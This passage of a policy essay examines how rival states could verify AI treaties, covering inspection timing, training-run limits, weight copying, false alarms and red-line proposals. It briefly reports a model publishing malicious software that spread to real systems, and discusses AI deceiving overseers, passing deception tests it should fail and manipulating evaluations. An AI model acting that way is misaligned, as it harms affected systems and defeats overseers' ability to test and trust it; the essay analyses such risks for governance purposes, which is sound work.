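| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The detection goals come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary. They apply to states where the agency has not ruled out undeclared nuclear material, and the agency may allow longer intervals for other states. It has since moved towards a separate inspection plan for each state.

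Even these goals don't guarantee a warning. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the bomb parts about three weeks before the inspectors returned, though it would still have to assemble the weapon. The IAEA's 2022 glossary accordingly describes inspections as a deterrent that works through the risk of early detection. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, reported wide disagreement about how timely detection needed to be, and whether inspectors should focus on earlier detection or more sensitive measurement. In practice, according to FDD (2017), an American policy institute, the agency gives more weight to establishing that no bomb's worth of material has gone missing over the year.

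The IAEA's conversion times were the same in 2022 as in 2001. The equivalent period for AI would probably shrink, and Gan's economic model estimates how fast. In the model, two countries pause AI development with one six months behind the other, while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it resumes after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. Detecting the violation ten months after it began would therefore be soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year afterwards, even though the visible gap between the countries had not changed.

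The figures are illustrative, and "harm" here means being overtaken. In the same example, the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first if it waited out a three-year pause and then restarted. But the general point holds as long as computing power keeps growing, so inspections under an AI treaty would need to become more frequent over time.

### A 90-day training run

The table assumes that the owner of the 10,000-chip cluster used earlier begins a forbidden 90-day training run just after a monthly check, and that every check works. It counts the harm as occurring on day 90, when the weights are finished, because a state can easily hide them after that. The response times of 30 and 75 days are also assumptions, because no government has ever responded to a violation of an AI treaty.

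| Type of check | Latest detection | With a 30-day response | With a 75-day response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Day 1 | Stopped on day 31 | Stopped on day 76 |
| Monthly | Day 30 | Stopped on day 60 | Day 105, too late |
| End of run | Day 90 | Day 120, too late | Day 165, too late |

Monthly checks leave little time to stop a 90-day training run. If the first check misses the run, the second catches it on day 60, and a 30-day response ends on the day the model is finished. A check at the end of the run comes too late, however quickly governments respond.

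Stopping a run also doesn't undo it, because developers save copies of the weights as they go. By day 60 the cluster would have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the European threshold. If the treaty's limit were 10²⁵, the state would have passed it on day 29, before the first monthly check. This is another reason to set the limit well below the level governments fear.

Detecting violations earlier requires more inspections. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally record fragments of the model they are training, and that inspectors examine a random sample of chips. If a state had 100,000 chips as fast as the H100 and training runs were limited to about 10²⁵ operations, inspecting some 770 chips a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run at least twice the limit. But the inspectors might not find it until 30 days after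 it ended. To catch runs in progress, Shavit suggests sampling continually and designing the inspections to detect runs that are only a fraction of the limit. Designing them to detect runs a third of the limit would roughly triple the number of inspections.

Governments could also try to respond faster. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that if all chips are in monitored buildings, an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one place. That takes minutes, but the inspected state could refuse. Giving the switch to its rival would also be dangerous. Harack and colleagues warn that an adversary could use emergency controls to gain an advantage in war or industrial competition. If several governments had to agree first, they might never use the switch.

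Harack and colleagues describe a way to avoid the wait, which they call greenlighting. The chips stay locked until inspectors have approved the plan for a training run, including its data and algorithms, so an unapproved run can't start. This works only on chips that have the lock, and a powerful state with unlimited physical access to the chips might be able to break it.

### After the model is finished

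The owner of a model as large as Kimi K3 could copy its 1.4 terabytes of weights to another site in about three hours over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection. Shavit notes that a finished model's weights can be copied undetectably, and that running the model takes much less specialized hardware than training it. If the harm is the escape of those weights, a monthly inspection has almost no chance of preventing it, and even an immediate alarm gives the two governments only about three hours to confer before the copy is complete.

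Only an automatic barrier is likely to be fast enough to prevent harm from a copied model. Harack and colleagues suggest training the model in a verified facility that encrypts it with keys from both states, so a copy would be useless until both states released their keys. But the states would have to install this system before training began.

Harack and colleagues nevertheless see advantages in checking models after training. Before training, inspectors can examine only the plan. During training, they can test unfinished versions, but the tests must be automatic, quick and use little computing power because they run many times. If the tests run on the training computers, the inspected state also has a better chance of learning the secret questions. After training, inspectors can study the plan, the training records and the finished model, with far more time and computing power.

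Harack and colleagues say a delay in verification "could be a feature, not a bug", although it could let a state finish a forbidden model before anyone caught it. An inspected state worries about revealing too much too soon, so it could deposit an encrypted record of each training run immediately and reveal the contents months later. The deposit would prevent the state from changing its account later. The two sides could gradually shorten the delay as they came to trust the system, but a false record might go unnoticed until the state had to reveal its contents.

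Daley objects that if a system catches a forbidden run only after the state has trained and copied the model, it "provides information, not a warning". He wants monitoring during training, a fast way to challenge suspicious activity, and graduated penalties, such as closer inspections or the suspension of market access.

His objection is hard to answer if one model could give its owner a lasting lead, or could do great damage if it leaked. It is weaker if a state would need several forbidden runs to gain much, because catching the first could prevent the rest. Delayed checks may also be the only ones a suspicious government will accept at first. They are a reasonable start to an agreement on moderately dangerous models, but a poor way to enforce a ban on the most dangerous ones.

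### Deterring a violation or preventing it

Governments can deter cheating with much less monitoring than they need to prevent it. In Gan's example, a country receives a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 if its rival catches the advance in time. At the start of the pause, a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to remove the temptation, because

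0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5

A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. It might cheat because it misjudged the odds or valued an AI lead more than its rival realized. Reducing its chance of success to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would accept in the example. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, but deterrence and prevention would still differ with other numbers.

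Behavior and use prohibitions mostly have to rely on deterrence. The malicious software that Claude Mythos 5 published in 2026 ran on fifteen real systems within about an hour, too quickly for a foreign inspector to intervene. Inspectors might learn from earlier tests that a model tended to do such things, which would at least give them reason to demand better safeguards. Of the six verification layers in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, only chip security features and network taps seem potentially able to track small-scale use.

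Discovering a violation after the harm is good enough when the harm is limited, investigators can identify the culprit, and other states can credibly punish it. A single drone strike that breaks a ban on autonomous attacks could meet all three conditions. It might kill one officer, with no further deaths unless the attacker struck again. Wreckage and radar tracks may show which state sent the drone, and other states can threaten that state's trade, territory and armed forces. The finding can still discourage the next strike if investigators take six months to establish that software chose the target, but it will probably discourage very little if they take more than nine years, as they did over the chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita.

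The release of a pathogen designed with AI could fail all three. Suppose new infections double every five days and doctors recognize the outbreak after 30 days. By then there would be 64 times as many new infections as at the start, and the number would still be rising. Any disease that spreads quickly between people creates the same problem. Investigators might first have to establish that the outbreak was deliberate, and the pathogen's genes might not show that its designer had used AI. The relevant conversations with a model could have taken place months earlier, on a computer that no longer exists. The threat of punishment would have done little to deter a small group willing to die.

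A government worried about pathogens therefore has to act before the release, by restricting what models can do, who can use them, or who can obtain the materials. Governments would also need to act before an AI-ordered nuclear launch, even though the country responsible would be obvious. The missiles could arrive in about half an hour, and a threat to punish that country afterwards would add little to the nuclear deterrence that had just failed.

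### The cost of acting early

Early checks lead to accusations before anyone has suffered harm, and many of the accusations will be wrong. The IAEA usually sets the false alarm rate in its statistical tests of nuclear accounts at 5 percent or less, to limit how many discrepancies its inspectors have to investigate. Suppose an AI inspectorate has a 5 percent false alarm rate and catches 90 percent of violations. If it checks 1,000 training runs a year, once each, and two of them break the rules, it will raise about 50 false alarms and about two correct ones.

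If inspectors instead checked each 90-day run once a month, and errors in one check didn't affect the next, about 14 percent of honest runs would set off at least one alarm. That would be 142 false accusations a year, with only two real violations to find. Continuous monitoring could be worse. Kimpson's power monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single chip. At the same rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips before accusing anyone.

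A correct alarm can also be disputed. After a drone strike, both sides at least know that somebody died. If inspectors find that an unused model can break into a hardened network, its owner can reply that the ability appeared unexpectedly, that the model was for defense, or that the inspectors trained the ability into it. Other governments may be reluctant to impose sanctions over a harm that never happened, especially after the mistaken suspicions about Iraq's weapons.

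The first response to an early alarm should therefore cause little loss and be easy to reverse, such as pausing the run for two weeks while inspectors repeat the test. For the 10,000-chip cluster, that would waste about 3.4 million chip-hours. A treaty could require the accuser to pay for them if the alarm was false. An innocent state would then be more willing to pause, and a hostile state would be less likely to raise alarms just to slow its rival.

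## How does checkability affect which lines are proposed?

Checkability can only partly explain which prohibitions people propose. Some proposals limit large training runs, which rivals could check in time because the runs take months and leave evidence in chips and electricity use. But the American and Chinese governments have mostly made promises about how people use AI in war, which a rival can hardly check at all.

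### Five proposals compared

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which is less than a page long, demands "verifiable" lines but doesn't list them or explain how to verify them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the campaign behind the call also wants independent experts to test models before deployment and an international body to audit compliance. The campaign's workshops have converged on six subjects: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and lethal autonomous weapons.

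Scientists from China and the West had drawn up a more specific list in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Most of the five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concern abilities. For example, one rules out any system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The line on power-seeking instead forbids actions. By 2026 several models could attack a whole simulated network without help, so they may already have crossed the line on cyberattacks, depending on how governments define the "serious financial losses" it mentions.

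The scientists also wanted to ban any system that could consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines. Without this ban, passing a test would be weak evidence that a system couldn't cross them. But this ban is also the hardest of the five to check, because a system that can deceive its testers might pass the test for deception too.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), is much more detailed. It aims to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until developers can do so safely. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

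| Proposal | What it would forbid | Kind of prohibition | Verification offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-lines campaign, 2025 | The call leaves the list to governments | Mostly capability, judging by the campaign's six subjects | Independent tests before deployment and an international audit body |
| Scientists' statement, 2024 | Self-copying, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, deceiving overseers | Mostly capability, one behavior | Registration of large models, international audits of national rules, proof from developers |
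| Draft superintelligence treaty, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | Capability, through limits on computing power and research | Chip tracking, inspectors at data centers, interviews, intelligence |
| US and Chinese leaders, 2024 to 2026 | Nuclear launch decisions without human control and, in the American account, major military operations without it | Use | None |
| UN weapons talks, up to November 2026 | Undecided; the subject is weapons that select and attack targets by themselves | Use | None agreed |

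The proposal that includes the most verification would limit computing power, while the governments' own statements address uses and include no verification. The four other draft treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compared fit this pattern because they all limit training operations. But the comparison was about such limits, so it may have left out other kinds of treaties.

### Why treaty drafters limit computing power

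Even an honest government would struggle to promise that its AI lacks a dangerous ability. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explains that abilities that could let a state dominate its rivals may emerge as a by-product of general progress. The state would then have to remove them, not just avoid adding them. It could instead promise that its AI would refuse to use such abilities, even on the government's orders, but nobody knows how to make refusals reliable. A full guarantee might also have to cover other technologies that the AI helped invent.

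A government knows how to keep a promise not to use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high could be catastrophic, and they consider it practical to verify compliance by tracking chips.

One proposed treaty would limit large training runs and also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. A rival would find this research much harder to check than a large training run. The treaty includes the research ban because better algorithms could otherwise make the training limit useless. A treaty covering only what inspectors could check easily would have left research out, so checkability seems to have affected how the bans were written more than which danger they address.

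It also matters who makes the proposal. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up some benefits of AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking sensitive information. They also say the political will for it doesn't yet exist. A research institute, unlike a president, can propose all this without having to defend it to voters, generals or investors.

### Why leaders make declarations about use

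Leaders may prefer such declarations because nobody can verify them. Neither government has to admit inspectors or modify a weapon, and each can deny having broken its word. Leaders may still benefit politically at home. AsiaOne reports that Bessent counted the Shenzhen understanding on military AI among the major achievements of Trump's trip. That same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries' data centers. The understanding did not require Washington to give up any of these restrictions.

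In September, the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese account of their meeting, which Lonergan quotes, still used the term "AI".

The other explanation is that the leaders were stating an interest they already shared, so neither needed to check the other. Suppose letting AI order a nuclear launch would help a state retaliate faster, which it values at 2, but would also add a risk of accidental war, which it values at minus 20. The state will then keep a human in charge whatever its rival does. Verification would add little, because the rival has nothing to gain by cheating. Bessent made a similar point when he said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

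Earlier American policy supports this explanation. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it would keep a human involved in all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It made this commitment two years before the joint statement in Lima and required nothing from China in return.

Shared interest explains the Lima statement better than the Shenzhen one. Few generals want software to start a nuclear war, but many may want it to choose targets faster than an enemy can. A promise about all major military operations therefore covers decisions where a state could gain by cheating, and only the American side reported making that promise. A good test would be whether each state keeps the promise when doing so puts it at a military disadvantage, for example by still requiring human approval in a battle it is losing to faster, automated weapons.

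### What twenty other governments have banned

Schwab and colleagues studied the rules of twenty "AI middle powers", which they define as jurisdictions that have some influence over AI but no company building the most advanced models. The sample includes the European Union, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, five researchers searched official sources and found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. They recorded 382 provisions on general-purpose AI and classified each prohibition by whether it targeted a capability, a use or a harmful outcome.

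Claude helped extract and code about 80 percent of the records. The researchers checked each of these against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 targeted a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions were in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. No prohibition defined a level of ability at which it would take effect. Only one concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerned offensive hacking. Schwab and colleagues contrast this with the international debate on red lines, which they say focuses largely on capabilities.

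Schwab and colleagues point out that uses are in one respect harder to check than capabilities, since a regulator can test for a capability before release but can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has broken it. They suggest that governments ban uses anyway because they regulate the people they can reach. A regulator in Kenya or Switzerland can't license a developer in California, but it may already supervise the local banks, websites and public agencies that use the developer's model.

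Many of these governments also banned things without planning how to detect violations. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56 percent specify no way to detect a breach. The same is true of 27 of the 39 absolute bans, which allow no exceptions. When a rule does specify a method, it usually has the regulated party monitor itself. Only 14 percent of those rules identify an independent monitor.

These findings apply only partly to agreements between rivals. A government can send police to search a company in its own territory, so a domestic ban can work without the monitoring that a treaty would need. The study excludes defense and national security rules, as well as everything issued by the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues chose the sample to cover a wide range of countries, and they warn against generalizing from it. They also don't put behavior in a separate category, so the capability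 group may include rules such as an Emirati principle against AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people.

### Banning what inspectors can measure

A checkable limit can miss the danger that prompted it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count. They did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, which satellites couldn't see, and both countries added thousands of warheads over the following years. The 1963 test ban had a similar gap, because it allowed underground testing.

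A limit on training operations can prohibit models that aren't dangerous and allow models that are. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Their limit would have prohibited both, although developers released the models' weights in 2025 and no known catastrophe resulted. Scher and colleagues also expect better algorithms and data to make models within the limit more capable before a treaty takes effect.

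*Verifying International Agreements on AI* shows how easily negotiators could end up restricting something measurable in place of what they want to prohibit. The RAND team thinks states could check many rules on large-scale AI if the rules concern measurable properties of models, training data or code. A limit on specialized military models might therefore become a limit on training with weapons data. Inspectors might be able to check 90 percent of a large model's data, but they could miss the rest because a developer could add it with little computing power. The RAND team notes that small models may often be enough for narrow military tasks, so a state could comply with the rule on large models and still build the weapon.

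Negotiators may also prefer to regulate training because monitoring deployment is difficult. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing a model's weights inside a data center and closely watching that building, but this would do nothing about copies that had already left.

States face the same problem when they decide whether to relax a limit. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) writes that verifiability "generally trades off against accuracy", meaning how well a condition captures whether the risk has fallen. A fixed expiry date is perfectly checkable, but AI may be no safer when the date arrives. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments could dispute its judgment. Finke suggests that if the parties feared AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, they would rank accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability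 and precedent.

Supporters of a crude limit can reply that states can improve it later. The two superpowers did eventually limit warheads, in a 1991 treaty that let inspectors check how many a missile carried. The 1987 Montreal Protocol at first required only a 50 percent cut in the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1990 its members agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. An imperfect agreement gave governments data, working institutions and some experience of each other's compliance, which they would have lacked if they had waited for a perfect one.

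How quickly limits can be tightened depends partly on the voting rule. Members of the Montreal Protocol can speed up existing cuts by a qualified majority vote that binds all of them. An agreement that needs unanimity for every change could keep crude limits for much longer. Scher and colleagues propose a small executive council, initially just the United States and China, so that the parties can adjust the limits quickly, though each would presumably need the other's consent.

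A crude limit can also create opponents of a better one. In 1972 the United States was ahead in putting several warheads on a missile and was reluctant to give up that advantage. A state that is good at training capable models with few operations would have the same reason to resist a lower limit. Companies would press for a higher one, and Finke warns that they would try to satisfy the conditions for relaxing a limit whether or not the danger had fallen. It took nineteen years to get from limits on launchers to inspections of warheads, which is far too slow for AI if models below a limit become more capable every year.

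Starting with a crude line is reasonable if it catches most of the danger now and somebody has the authority to change it. Neither condition is certain for AI, but a training limit comes closer to meeting them than a ban on a vaguely defined ability, because both sides could at least agree on whether they had changed the number.

### Other reasons to choose a line

The UN talks on autonomous weapons suggest that military value can matter more than checkability. Inspectors could examine a drone more easily than a nuclear command system, yet the United States and China have made a joint promise about nuclear launches while the UN talks have stalled.

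In October 2026 a group of 50 states proposed holding 25 days of negotiations the following year on a binding agreement. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian, says Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable. The United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls under the existing laws of war.

At the Geneva conference that November, Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The participants agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*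 (2026) describes no firm commitment to rein in the weapons. Russia objected to negotiating at all, before anyone had settled what inspectors would check. Autonomous drones are useful in current wars, whereas keeping a human in charge of nuclear launches requires the armed forces to give up very little.

Commercial interest could produce a similar pattern. Euronews reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's limit would stop leading companies from training new flagship models, while a rule about nuclear launches wouldn't affect their sales. The evidence from middle powers is mixed. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted bills with some of the most demanding duties for developers, while several countries with larger AI industries prefer voluntary rules. But none of the four bills has become law, and countries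 without a leading developer still rarely ban capabilities.

Existing law explains the middle powers' choices better. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions are most common where criminal law, online safety rules or another legal tradition already covered similar acts, such as manipulation or harm to children. Public alarm might also explain this pattern, since voters already understand these harms. But AI-designed pathogens are alarming too, and the study found only one prohibition on help with weapons of mass destruction. That favors existing law, although governments may have put other bans in the defense rules that the study excluded.

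Several of these explanations can be true at once. The following evidence would help to separate them.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Checkability | Governments propose training limits soon after a successful trial of inspection equipment, while their other interests stay the same |
| Military value | States with advanced drone programs reject limits even when inspectors could check them cheaply |
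| Commercial interest | A government becomes more willing to limit a capability after its own companies stop competing for it |
| Public alarm | Proposals follow well-publicized incidents and concern the same harm, whether or not anyone can check them |
| Existing law | Bans appear first where a statute or treaty already covers the act without AI |

The US proposal for an incident channel came two months after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins, which fits the explanation that alarm prompts such proposals. But one case can't rule out coincidence, and the channel also required little of either side.

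The best evidence would be negotiation records and earlier drafts. A published proposal doesn't include the lines its drafters rejected because nobody could check them, so comparing only published proposals may understate the effect of checkability. Interviews with drafters could help, though drafters may say they dropped a line because it couldn't be verified when they actually feared losing a weapon or a market.

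### Starting with little trust

Lonergan argues for starting with confidence-building measures. Both governments treat AI as central to their rivalry, but both also worry that it could draw them into an unintended war. In a 2021 paper on military AI, China warned that the technology could deepen strategic miscalculation. The dialogue and incident channel would be easier to accept because they would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them. They could still reduce the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack.

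During the Cold War, one series of confidence-building measures grew into inspections. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to announce military maneuvers involving more than 25,000 troops at least three weeks ahead. In Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to six weeks, and agreed that a host could not refuse an inspection of suspicious activity. But this took eleven years, and the Soviet Union accepted inspections only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. A channel on AI may never develop into anything stronger, and leaders could cite it as a reason to delay stricter limits.

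In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a state can rationally hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival is holding back too, so talks alone won't stop a race. In her view, the two countries need only agree that neither benefits from AI that escapes control or enables a catastrophic biological or cyber attack. They don't have to agree on privacy, censorship or military use.

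Wagman therefore proposes that the rival states negotiate a set of warning signs and the response to each. The signs might include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or a sharp rise in the use of computing power. If the signs showed that dangerous abilities were developing faster than safeguards, both sides would slow or pause specified work. She considers perfect verification impossible, so she aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that compliance is the better choice.

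Wagman's plan would trigger a response before a model becomes dangerous, but it depends on seeing the signs. From outside, a rival might notice a large increase in computing power, while it would need access to a company's records to learn how much research AI was doing or how often a model had tried to manipulate a test. A state that reported such a sign would trigger a pause in its own program, so it would have a strong reason to keep quiet. Wagman recognizes that placing independent evaluators inside companies, as Anthropic's chief executive has proposed, doesn't by itself solve this problem between rival states.

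Officials could use Lonergan's dialogue to prepare for Wagman's pact. They could agree on how to measure AI's share of research, or on what counts as an attempt to manipulate a test, without admitting inspectors. Each country could then collect its own figures. Negotiating access to each other's records would be harder.
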